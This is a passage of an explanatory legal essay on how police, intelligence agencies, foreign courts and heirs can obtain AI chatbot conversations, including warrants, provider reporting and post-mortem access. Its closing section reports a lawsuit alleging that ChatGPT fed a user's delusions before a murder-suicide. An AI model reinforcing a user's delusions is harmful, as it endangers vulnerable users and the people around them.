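The second row is a problem for chatbot users because chatbots fit better in the remote computing class, and the text would then let police use a subpoena. The court in *Warshak* held the Act unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government obtain emails without a warrant, but that decision binds federal courts in only four states. Elsewhere, users depend largely on the companies' own policies for protection. According to Pfefferkorn, requiring a warrant for contents has been standard among technology companies since *Warshak*.

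OpenAI follows that practice. Under its policy in effect since January 1 (OpenAI, 2026), it gives American police the contents of conversations only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. For other data, it accepts a subpoena or court order. The request must clearly identify the account, the kinds of records and the period. Before disclosing anything, OpenAI notifies the user, who then has a chance to object. It withholds this notice only if the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional, such as when notice could endanger somebody.

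Anthropic is less specific. On its help page about government requests, the company promises to disclose user information only in response to "valid legal process", such as a subpoena or warrant, or in an emergency (Anthropic). It doesn't say that obtaining conversations requires more than a subpoena. EFF, a digital rights group, has suggested that Anthropic be more precise.

Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported that a new privacy policy, effective July 8, would let Anthropic share Claude users' conversations with police on its own "good faith belief", without a subpoena or warrant. That report relied on other people's reviews of the policy, and the help page doesn't mention this power. If the policy does allow this, the Stored Communications Act could still restrict what Anthropic may disclose.

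The policy of xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, was also ambiguous when Pfefferkorn examined it in March 2026. It required "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant" without specifying which applied to conversations. The company now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), and its guidelines direct police to an online form. Google has long told American police that they need a warrant for content such as emails, documents and photos. Conversations with Gemini seem to belong in that group.

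A company can change its policy at any time. If the Act turned out not to cover chatbots and a provider accepted a subpoena, the user would have only the Fourth Amendment to rely on and might not learn of the request in time to challenge it.

### Phones, consent and known suspects

In August 2026, Waldvogel and De Vynck counted 12 civil and criminal cases in which chatbot conversations had reached court. In many of them, the police or an opposing party found the transcripts by searching the user's own device, according to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. Police don't have to present in court everything they collect, so they may well have read chats in other cases too.

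Under *Riley*, people can refuse a phone search unless the police have a warrant. Michael Price, a lawyer at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that most people consent anyway. In September 2025, police in Springfield, Missouri, woke a student named Ryan Schaefer, whom they suspected of damaging 17 cars in a campus parking lot. He agreed to let them search his phone. At about 3:47 a.m. on the night of the damage, he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if he had smashed several cars, and later whether anyone could know it was him. He pleaded guilty, and in July 2026 a judge sentenced him to five years of probation.

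Consent to a phone search is especially broad when the phone has an assistant app, because the app gives police access to years of conversations stored on the provider's servers as well as what is on the phone. People who agree to a search can limit it, for instance to text messages from one week, but those woken by the police are unlikely to think of that.

Joey Jackson, a CNN legal analyst quoted by ABC 17 News, said that this type of evidence can reveal a person's motive and state of mind, as Google searches do. Schaefer's questions pointed fairly clearly to guilt, but other questions are more ambiguous. In the arson case over the Lachman and Palisades fires in Los Angeles, prosecutors alleged that the defendant had asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. An arsonist preparing an excuse or a frightened smoker might ask that. The question shows that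 he was thinking about blame, but prosecutors need other evidence to show what he did.

Police can also ask the provider for a named suspect's records. Pfefferkorn reports that the FBI used a warrant to get one suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. The warrant is sealed, so the public cannot see which law the FBI relied on. But the FBI's choice of a warrant suggests that federal investigators do not think a subpoena is enough.

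A warrant does not settle every objection. Richard Kim, the former chief executive of Zero Edge, is charged with defrauding its investors. In June 2026 his lawyers asked Judge Lorna Schofield to block the government's demand to OpenAI for his ChatGPT records. *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* (Lee, 2026) reports that they called the demand too broad, disputed its dates and said the records would reveal his privileged conversations with them. Schofield told OpenAI not to respond until she ruled.

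According to Suarez and Mieczkowski, she then refused to cancel the warrant and did not decide the privilege question, but Kim could still claim privilege over particular items later. By then, prosecutors may already have read them. In *Heppner*, the government set the disputed documents aside until the judge ruled, which is a better way to handle chats that may contain a defendant's trial preparation.

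### How often governments ask

The largest providers receive few requests for their size, but the number is growing quickly. The figures below come from OpenAI's transparency reports for late 2024 and late 2025, its current *Trust & transparency* page, and Anthropic's latest report. Content requests are for what users typed or what the assistant answered. Non-content requests are for account details such as a name or email address.

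| Company and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Content requests to OpenAI rose more than elevenfold in a year and a half. In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests it received, covering 84 accounts, and to 146 of the 224 non-content requests, covering 307 accounts. It has not yet said how many of the 2026 requests led to disclosure. Anthropic answered both of the content requests it received, which concerned eight accounts, but only seven of the 20 other requests. When Anthropic (2026) updated its transparency page in July, the newest report listed was still the one for late 2025.

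These totals leave out every search of a suspect's phone or computer, so they do not measure how often police read chats. They also show little about how intrusive each request was, since one warrant might cover a single afternoon's conversation and another might cover everything in the account.

Google's experience suggests that demand can grow quickly once investigators learn that a company holds useful data. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

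### Searching every user to find one

The warrants in the xAI and Kim cases named a known suspect. A *reverse warrant* instead requires a company to identify users who did a certain thing. A geofence warrant is one kind. Another is the keyword warrant, which is used to identify people who searched for a particular phrase, such as the address of a house that later burned down.

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data falls between the two. An undercover agent was chatting online with the administrator of several child-abuse sites, whom investigators knew only by a username. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies, including a question about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In September 2025, federal authorities in Maine obtained a warrant that described the account by that prompt, its approximate date and ChatGPT's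 replies. They wanted the user's name, internet addresses and other account information for April 2025.

OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet. Pfefferkorn reports in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that the government arrested a suspect, though OpenAI's data may not have led to the arrest. She considers this warrant properly limited because the agent's conversations gave good reason to suspect whoever had typed the prompt, and hardly anyone else could have received the same long replies.

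A broader request would be much harder to defend. Suppose someone slashes the landlord's tyres and the police have no suspect. They might ask OpenAI to name every user who had mentioned the building's address in the previous month. The list would include the tenant who complained about the noise, but it might also include neighbours, someone thinking of renting there and a courier who couldn't find the entrance.

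The main objection is that a warrant needs probable cause, and the police have no particular reason to suspect most people on such a list. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a geofence warrant was a "general warrant", the kind of open-ended search the Fourth Amendment was meant to prevent. Google had to look through hundreds of millions of accounts to answer it. In *Chatrie*, the government argued that the police need only show that the company's database probably contains information that will help solve the crime. The Supreme Court did not choose between these positions.

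Reverse warrants can also leave too many decisions to the police. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined Kagan's opinion, wrote separately that the later stages of the *Chatrie* search were unconstitutional because the warrant gave officers no criteria for narrowing the list. The officers first asked for more data on all 19 people and reduced the number only because Google insisted. The extra data showed some of those people travelling to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

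Police access to chatbot records also raises a concern about free expression. EFF says people might stop asking chatbots, for example, how to get abortion pills or stay safe at a protest if police could demand a list of everyone who had asked. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's highest court said that judges must examine warrants for search history with "scrupulous exactitude" because searching for information is a form of expression. This argument is stronger for chats because a prompt usually contains more of the person's own thinking than a search term does.

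*Seymour* also shows why police want these warrants. Investigators had no suspects in a house fire that killed five people in Denver, and they found some by asking Google who had searched for the address in the preceding 15 days. The court allowed the evidence under the good-faith exception, as the appeals court did in *Smith*. A complete ban on reverse warrants would leave some serious crimes unsolved. A judge could instead allow only searches for text as distinctive as the Maine prompt, limit them to a short period, and bar the company from revealing anything if more than a few accounts match.

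Assistant memory could make reverse searches more intrusive than keyword warrants. A keyword search finds people who typed certain words. A provider could use a language model to search conversations by meaning, or search its saved memories and inferred profiles for users who seem angry at a landlord. Some of the people it found would never have said they were angry, because memories and profiles can go beyond what users told the assistant. A judge should not accept a software's inference as probable cause to identify anyone.

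Pfefferkorn reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that the Stored Communications Act probably does not authorise reverse searches. OpenAI's requirement that a request clearly identify the account also gives it a reason to refuse a demand to identify everyone who typed a phrase. But Pfefferkorn notes that if OpenAI could find one account from a prompt, it can presumably find many, and its policy would not stop a court from ordering it to. Google complied with geofence warrants for years before it changed how it stored location data and could no longer answer them.

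## When does the state get the record without a warrant, or from abroad?

OpenAI received 146 government requests for conversations in the first half of 2026. In the same period, it sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse that passes such reports to police. Nobody needed a warrant for these reports because the company sent them itself. Governments can also get a user's record without an American warrant through intelligence surveillance, data brokers and foreign courts, though there is much less public evidence that anyone has used these methods to get records from an AI assistant.

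### When the provider reports the user

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a user's conversation can reach the police. Software scans what users write and how they behave for signs of violence or other forbidden activity. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation, the messages around it and any pattern in the account. They may dismiss the alert, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

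If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception lets a provider give a government agency the contents of communications if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. No judge has to approve, and the exception doesn't require the company to disclose anything. OpenAI's test is a little stricter because the Act doesn't require the danger to be imminent. Anthropic makes a similar exception for emergencies that may cause "imminent physical harm or death". The Fourth Amendment offers users little help here because it restrains the government, not a company that searches its own servers on its own initiative.

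OpenAI contacted the FBI about a man in Palm Beach County, Florida, who had repeatedly described plans to harm his ex-girlfriend, according to TechSpot, a technology news site. Local police found that the man, Darren Zhou, had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty to charges over the stalking and threats, and a judge sentenced him to eight years of probation. Because the police had evidence besides the chats, this is a fairly strong example of a useful report by OpenAI.

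Federal law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it, but doesn't require them to search for it. OpenAI says a report may include information about the user and the child as well as the material itself. The company may file several reports about one person, so the number of reports is not a count of suspects.

Congress had a constitutional reason to require reporting but not searching. If it ordered companies to search their users' files, courts might treat the companies as agents of the government, and the Fourth Amendment would apply to the search. Human review can also affect whether police need a warrant, because when OpenAI's staff have already read a threat, police who read the same passage learn nothing the company didn't know. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open email attachments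 that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Some other appeals courts have disagreed.

Police can also ask for emergency disclosure themselves. OpenAI requires them to explain why they have no time to get a warrant and how the data would avert the danger. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to one of ten such requests. Caution is sensible because criminals posing as police have used fake emergency requests to get customers' data from technology companies.

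An officer who has time to get a warrant can first use a preservation request under the Stored Communications Act, which requires the provider to keep a copy of the record for 90 days, renewable for another 90, without a judge's approval. The police still need legal process to read the copy, but the user can no longer destroy it by deleting the chat. Anthropic received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025.

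### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attack killed eight people and injured at least 25, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

OpenAI's software flagged one of the shooter's accounts in June 2025, eight months before the attack, and staff reviewed it, according to a letter that OpenAI's vice president of global policy sent to Canada's AI minister after the attack (O'Leary, 2026). The company banned the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning" and did not contact the police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's page that cites the Wall Street Journal, says about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

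After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account. The system meant to detect returning banned users had missed it.

OpenAI has since lowered its threshold. It now accepts that someone may pose an imminent risk without mentioning a target, a method and a time in the chat, and it consults mental health and behavioural experts about difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under these criteria if it found the account today. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who come back after a ban.

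According to the letter, work on the new criteria began "several months ago", so OpenAI may have been using them before the attack. If so, it could have rechecked the accounts it had already banned for violence, which would have affected far fewer people than scanning everyone's conversations more aggressively. A report might still not have prevented the shooting, because the police would have needed to find the user, recognise the danger and have legal grounds to act.

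The Stored Communications Act defines a "governmental entity" as an American one. Read literally, its emergency exception would let OpenAI send a Canadian user's messages to the FBI but not directly to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Congress could easily fix this, and should, because going through another country's police makes little sense when lives are at risk.

### The cost of reporting more people

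Violent plans are rare, so even accurate software would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose a billion people use an assistant in a given week and 1,000 of them are planning violence. The software catches 99% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags only one in every 1,000 other users. The share of flagged users who are actually dangerous is then:

990 ÷ (990 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.1%

Human reviewers would have to clear about 1,000 harmless people for each dangerous one. That ratio is based on invented numbers, and nobody outside OpenAI can replace them with real ones. TechSpot notes that the company hasn't said how often it reports users to the police.

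Some of the mistakes would be serious. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article supporting mandatory reporting, accepts that police may visit people who have broken no law and that a startled person may react in a way that leads to violence. It proposes having experts screen the reports first. That would help, but OpenAI already had people reviewing the Tumbler Ridge account, and they reportedly disagreed about it.

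Other people might stop asking for help. Digital Rights Foundation's *Over a Million Users Weekly Show Suicidal Intent on ChatGPT* cites OpenAI's estimate that more than a million users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's test for calling the police concerns harm to others, but someone in a crisis may not know that. EFF gives the example of a person asking how to escape an abusive relationship. That person might well describe violence and their own anger about it.

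There is some evidence for this kind of deterrence. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in 2013. But reading an encyclopedia is very different from confiding in an AI companion, so the study can't show how many people would keep quiet about their troubles.

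Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law professor at the University of Calgary, called reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy adds that mandatory reporting would make companies monitor private conversations on a large scale and would apply only once harm was already close.

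Canada's government has so far proposed something more modest. Bill C-34, introduced on June 10, 2026 (Torys, *Bill C-34*, 2026), would require companies to report their criteria and procedures for notifying the police (JURIST, *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots*, 2026). This is close to what law professor Michael Geist urged in March (*More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but objected that it would not require companies to report violent content to the police (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September she also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

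The federal bill is the better starting point. A company that faces penalties for missing a threat has a strong incentive to report doubtful cases to the police, who would have to sort through them with less context than the company had. Published criteria would be more useful if companies also had to publish how many users they reported and how many of those reports the police found justified.

### Intelligence surveillance

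Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each person. The law expired on June 12, 2026, after Congress missed the deadline to renew it, but collection has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that in March a special court reportedly approved the programme for a year, and that existing approvals remain valid until they run out. The current approval runs out on March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

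The agencies may target only people who are not "US persons" (chiefly citizens and permanent residents) and whom they reasonably believe to be abroad. They must be seeking foreign intelligence, a much looser condition than suspicion of a crime. They select each target by an identifier such as an email address, and had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A company that receives a directive under the programme must help.

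The government also collects Americans' messages when they write to a foreign target. The FBI can search the collected material for those messages without a warrant, and did so 7,413 times in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. An American who confides only in ChatGPT isn't writing to a foreign target, so this collection would seldom include their conversation log. But a target's log could contain a good deal about an American friend or relative.

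Congress was still arguing about renewal in late November. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress arrived, while Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups wanted to require a warrant for searches of Americans' communications. That requirement would not protect a ChatGPT user in Berlin or Nairobi. A complete lapse of the law would protect foreign users much better, because the agencies would generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

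AI companies probably fall within the programme. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of companies that must help, so that it covers service providers with access to equipment used to transmit or store communications. This definition fits a chatbot company better than the 1986 categories in the Stored Communications Act do. The transition rules plainly keep old directives in force, but it is less clear whether the government could now send a directive to a company that has never received one.

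The FBI can also issue a national security letter without a judge's approval if it certifies that the information is relevant to a terrorism or counterintelligence investigation. The letter can demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records from a communications provider, but not conversations. It often comes with a gag order that bars the company from telling the user. The company may ask a court to review the order, and the FBI has to reconsider many gag orders after three years or when the investigation closes. OpenAI says it notifies users once it is legally free to.

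The published figures don't show whether the agencies have used these powers on AI providers. American law makes companies report national security demands in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 demands of all kinds for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for the whole of 2024, so either company may have received none. The agencies can legally use these powers on assistant memory, but no such use is publicly documented.

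### Buying the data

American agencies sometimes buy information they would otherwise need legal process to demand. The Stored Communications Act restricts what a covered provider may give the government directly, but a private company that lawfully gets account records from the provider can sell them to an agency. Privacy groups call this the data broker loophole, and EFF and more than 25 other organisations asked Congress in November 2026 to close it.

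Federal agencies have bought other kinds of personal data for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data without warrants, and the National Security Agency later acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet use. In June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups told a federal judge that agencies still collect Americans' data in bulk, partly by buying it, according to MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026).

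Assistant conversations have reached the data market at least once. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension with millions of users, was copying their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. The extension's owner shared them with a data broker for marketing analysis. The extension took the text from users' browsers, where the assistant companies' privacy promises have no effect, and the companies themselves sold nothing. Koi's report doesn't show that any government agency bought the conversations, but an agency that wanted to would not have had to approach OpenAI.

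The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether buying such data counts as a search. An agency would argue that it only bought what anyone could buy. But if people keep their privacy in records that a company holds for them, as the Court held about location data in *Chatrie*, a broker shouldn't be able to end that privacy by selling the records. Gorsuch's comparison with a valet fits here, because a valet who sells the car to the police has sold something that belongs to the driver.

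### Orders from inside the European Union

Since August 18, 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to demand data directly from a company's office in another. Before the e-Evidence Regulation applied, they generally had to ask the other country's authorities to get it, which could take months. The conditions for such an order depend on what it asks for:

| | Data that identifies the user | Conversations |
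|---|---|---|
| Who must issue or approve the order | A prosecutor or judge | A judge or court |
| Offences covered | Any crime | Crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and certain others linked to terrorism, child abuse, cybercrime or payment fraud |
| Notice to the country where the company has its office | Not required | Required, unless the crime took place and the person lives in the country that issued the order |
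| Time limit | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |

The notified country can refuse on limited grounds, such as a legal privilege, press freedom or a manifest breach of fundamental rights. A company that ignores an order risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

The Regulation may not cover every assistant. A service that processes data for its users falls within it only if storing the data is a "defining component" of the service. An early chatbot that saved nothing might have fallen outside it, but that argument is much weaker for an assistant that keeps years of conversations and memories.

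Suppose a nurse in Cologne uses ChatGPT to plan a trip to a protest at a French port, and somebody burns down a warehouse there. A French judge investigating the arson could order OpenAI's Irish company, which serves users in the European Economic Area, to produce her conversations. France would have to notify Ireland, where the company is, but not Germany, where she lives, and no German judge would have to see the order. OpenAI's published policy still normally requires non-Irish authorities to go through Irish legal process, but it took effect in January, before the Regulation applied.

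American authorities might also be able to get the nurse's records. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider under American jurisdiction that is served with an American warrant must hand over data it controls, even if the data is abroad. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI in San Francisco controls the records of its Irish company. Because the nurse is a foreigner outside the United States, Section 702 would also allow American intelligence agencies to target her if they expected to acquire foreign intelligence.

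### Britain's direct line to American companies

The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements under which a foreign government can send its orders directly to American providers. Agreements with Britain and Australia are in force. An order must concern a serious crime, identify a specific person, account or device, and be open to review by a judge or other independent authority. It may not target Americans or anyone in the United States.

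Britain has used its agreement heavily. The US Justice Department told Congress in November 2024 that British authorities had sent American companies more than 20,000 requests in about two years, nearly all of them to intercept communications as they happened. The figures cover every kind of online service, so we can't tell how many requests concerned assistants, but they show how quickly requests multiply once police no longer have to go through another country's courts.

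For a user in Manchester, the main protection is therefore British law. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a government minister issues a warrant to intercept communications or obtain stored ones, and a senior judge must normally approve it before it takes effect. The Act's definition of a communication includes signals "between a person and a thing", so British lawyers can largely avoid the American argument about whether talking to a machine counts as communication.

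The same Act lets ministers order a company to keep the technical ability to hand over readable data, which can include removing encryption the company itself applied. The company may not reveal the order without permission. In early 2025, after news reports that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. In August, American officials said Britain had dropped the demand, but news outlets later reported a new order limited to British users' data.

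The government faces no such obstacle with an ordinary assistant, because the provider can already read the conversations. Orders of this kind would matter more if a provider tried to build an assistant whose memory it couldn't read.

### China's duty to cooperate

Chinese police and security agencies can demand a company's data without an independent judge's approval. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and the Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when the authorities collect data for criminal investigations or national security. The agencies must follow approval procedures, but these are internal to the state.

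China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, also require a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity to keep the records and report it to the authorities. This duty covers any illegal activity, which in China can include criticizing the government, while OpenAI's test requires a risk of physical harm.

These laws can reach people who have never been to China. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a popular free assistant, said in its 2025 privacy policy that it stored users' data on servers in China. In June of that year, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app from their German stores because the company had not shown that German users' data was safe from Chinese authorities. The danger comes from where the conversations go. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and a person who runs one on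 their own computer need not send anything to China.

Chinese officials run a similar risk when they use American assistants. In a February 2026 report on misuse of its products, OpenAI said it had banned an account linked to someone in Chinese law enforcement. According to the report, the user had tried to plan a covert influence campaign against Japan's prime minister and had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other secret operations.

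## Who gets the record when the user dies?

When an American user dies, the provider can usually refuse to give the family the text of the user's conversations unless the user consented to disclosure while alive. Relatives who can unlock the user's phone often read the conversations anyway. Some families want the record deleted, and others want to keep a companion app running or build an imitation of the dead person from their messages. The law treats each of these wishes differently.

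Suppose the tenant from the earlier examples dies in an accident and their sister handles the estate. She needs to find a life insurance policy, and she wants to know how the tenant was feeling in their last few weeks. The log may help with both. It also contains details of her own illness, which she would rather nobody else read about.

### What the model act requires

Almost every US state has adopted some version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, or RUFADAA. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, completed it in 2015. The act gives rights to the personal representative, meaning the executor named in the will or the administrator a court appoints if there isn't one. To decide what that person may see, it looks for the user's instructions in a fixed order:

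1. If the provider has an online tool for choosing what happens to the account after death, and the user used it, that choice prevails, even over a will. The user must have been able to change it at any time.
2. If the provider has no such tool, or the user ignored it, an instruction in a will or another written record applies.
3. If the user left no instruction at all, the provider's terms of service apply.

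The act is stricter about the contents of communications, which the provider must disclose only if the user consented or a court directs it to. The representative has to send a written request, a death certificate and proof of appointment, plus the document that records the user's consent, unless the user gave it through the online tool. The provider can also ask for a court finding, for instance that disclosure is needed to settle the estate.

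The representative can get most other records unless the user prohibited it, including a catalogue of the people the user communicated with and when. An email account's catalogue might help an executor find a forgotten bank or insurer, but a chatbot's would be less useful for this because it would list only the chatbot.

ChatGPT has no online tool for executors, according to veda.ng, a personal website that applies the act to AI memory. The controls OpenAI lists for consumer accounts, such as memory settings and account deletion, are for users to operate while alive. The tenant's will therefore matters a great deal, and it has to be specific. Permission to read a Gmail account does not cover ChatGPT, as veda.ng points out. A clause covering the contents of all electronic communications, including conversations with AI assistants, would give the sister a much better claim.

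Many people die without a will, and those under 18 generally can't make one. Without a will, the sister would have to rely on OpenAI's terms, under which users own what they type. That might help her argue with the company, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to give her a copy.

She could also argue that the chats are not contents. The model act borrows its definition of contents from the Stored Communications Act, which may not cover chatbots. If it doesn't, the chats are ordinary digital records, which a provider must disclose to the representative unless the user prohibited it. A New York judge reasoned similarly in *Matter of Scandalios* (2019), ordering Apple to let a widower retrieve his late husband's photographs because stored photographs were not communications. veda.ng assumes that logs, saved memories and ChatGPT's continually updated profile of the user all count as contents, which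 is probably right for logs. But a ruling that the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover chatbots would both weaken users' protection against lawsuits and make it easier for executors to read their chats.

### Consent from the estate

John Ajemian died in a cycling accident in 2006, leaving a Yahoo email account and no will. His brother and sister, who represented the estate, asked for the emails, and Yahoo replied that the Stored Communications Act forbade it to hand them over. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo!, Inc.* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts disagreed. The Act allows disclosure with "lawful consent", and the court held that the representatives could give that consent on Ajemian's behalf, although he had never said what he wanted.

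The family still didn't get the emails, because consent allows a provider to disclose them but doesn't require it to. Yahoo also argued that its terms of service let it refuse, and the court sent that question back to the trial judge more than 11 years after Ajemian's death.

Massachusetts had not adopted the model act when *Ajemian* was decided. In states that have, the act normally requires the user's own consent before a provider can be compelled to disclose contents, so it protects a dead user's secrets better than *Ajemian* does. The ruling still helps a family whose provider is willing to cooperate, because it rejects the objection that federal law prohibits disclosure.

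### What the companies offer

Most large technology companies have some procedure for a dead user's account, though they designed these mainly for email, photos and social media. van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou (2025), in *Dead Men Tell No Tales*, compared five of them:

| Company | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A close relative or authorised representative | Ask to close the account, transfer its funds or obtain data |
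| Apple | A contact chosen by the user, with an access key and a death certificate | Download selected iCloud data, but not saved passwords or payment details |
| Microsoft | Someone with a court order or subpoena | Obtain data from Outlook, OneDrive and other Microsoft accounts |
| Meta | A contact chosen by the user | Manage a memorial page or delete the account, but not read messages |
| X | A verified relative or the estate | Have the account deactivated, but not see its contents |

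Google also has an Inactive Account Manager, which waits until an account has been idle for a set period, then sends data the user has selected to people the user has named. The model act gives priority to this kind of tool. Anyone relying on it for Gemini should check that their selection includes their conversations. Apple's programme might give the tenant's sister a ChatGPT export saved in iCloud, but it wouldn't give her access to the ChatGPT account itself.

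The researchers also read the privacy policies of popular assistants and companions, including ChatGPT, Claude, Character.AI and Replika. They found rules about deletion for living users but little protection for dead users' data.

OpenAI has since added a feature, Trusted Contact, whose name could mislead families. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that adults can nominate a friend or relative whom the company may alert if its systems and reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. The alerts contain no transcripts, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Launches “Trusted Contact” in ChatGPT*. A user who nominates a sister has therefore not consented to her reading the conversations after the user's death. OpenAI could easily add a question about that to the same screen.

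### An account as an inheritance

German law starts from the opposite assumption. In 2012 an underground train in Berlin struck and killed a 15-year-old girl. Her parents wanted to know whether she had killed herself, partly because the train driver was seeking compensation. Her mother had the girl's Facebook password, but Facebook had turned the account into a memorial page, which nobody could log in to.

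On July 12, 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the parents of a girl who had died had inherited her contract with Facebook, including the right to see her account. Under German law, heirs inherit private letters and diaries, and the court saw no reason to treat digital messages differently. Facebook's terms on memorial pages could not take that right away.

Facebook objected that the girl's friends had written to her in confidence. The court answered that a sender addresses a message to an account and can't control who eventually reads it. The recipient might show it to others, and heirs might read it after the recipient dies, as they might read a letter. The court also held that European data protection law allowed Facebook to disclose the friends' messages, given the contract and the parents' legitimate interest.

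The ruling fits an assistant in one respect, because there is usually no human correspondent whose confidence an heir might breach. But the log can contain a lot about people who never wrote to the assistant. The court's answer about senders covers people like the girl's friends, who chose to write to her. It doesn't address objections from the tenant's sister, who never chose to have her illness described to ChatGPT, or from a friend whose affair the tenant discussed there.

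Facebook then gave the parents a memory stick containing a PDF of more than 14,000 pages. In 2020 the same court said this was not enough, and that the parents had to be able to look around the account as their daughter could, without actively using it. The same rule applied to ChatGPT would let heirs read the chats and the memory page, but probably not an inferred profile that the user could never see.

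### Data protection for the dead

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation lets living people obtain or erase their data. Under recital 27, it doesn't apply to the dead, but each country may make its own rules for their data. Denmark extends the protection for ten years after death.

People in France have more say, because they can leave instructions for a company to keep, erase or pass on their data after they die, and can name someone to carry out the instructions. Instructions left with a particular company require the person's specific consent, so accepting its general terms isn't enough, and those terms can't cancel the right. A user in Lyon could therefore tell OpenAI to erase everything and ask a friend to make sure it does.

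If a French user leaves no instructions, the heirs can obtain the information they need to settle the estate, receive digital items that resemble family keepsakes, and have accounts closed. The tenant's sister could probably use such a rule to find the insurance policy, but she would have a much weaker claim to a confession about an affair. For an assistant, this is a better default than Germany's because it distinguishes between a family's practical needs and its curiosity.

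English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property, physical things and legal claims such as debts. Britain's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that something digital can be property even if it is neither. Parliament was mainly thinking of assets like cryptocurrency. The Act doesn't declare that chats are property or require a provider to open an account, and English courts have generally refused to treat information itself as property. An heir may well inherit copyright in what the user wrote, but that mostly gives a right to stop other people copying the text, not a right to obtain it.

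### The missing Soelberg conversations

In early August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. For months, he had told ChatGPT that he believed people were conspiring against him. That December, First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, Microsoft and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. The bank alleges that ChatGPT fed Soelberg's delusions, including one that his mother's printer was a surveillance device (Courthouse News, *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, 2025).

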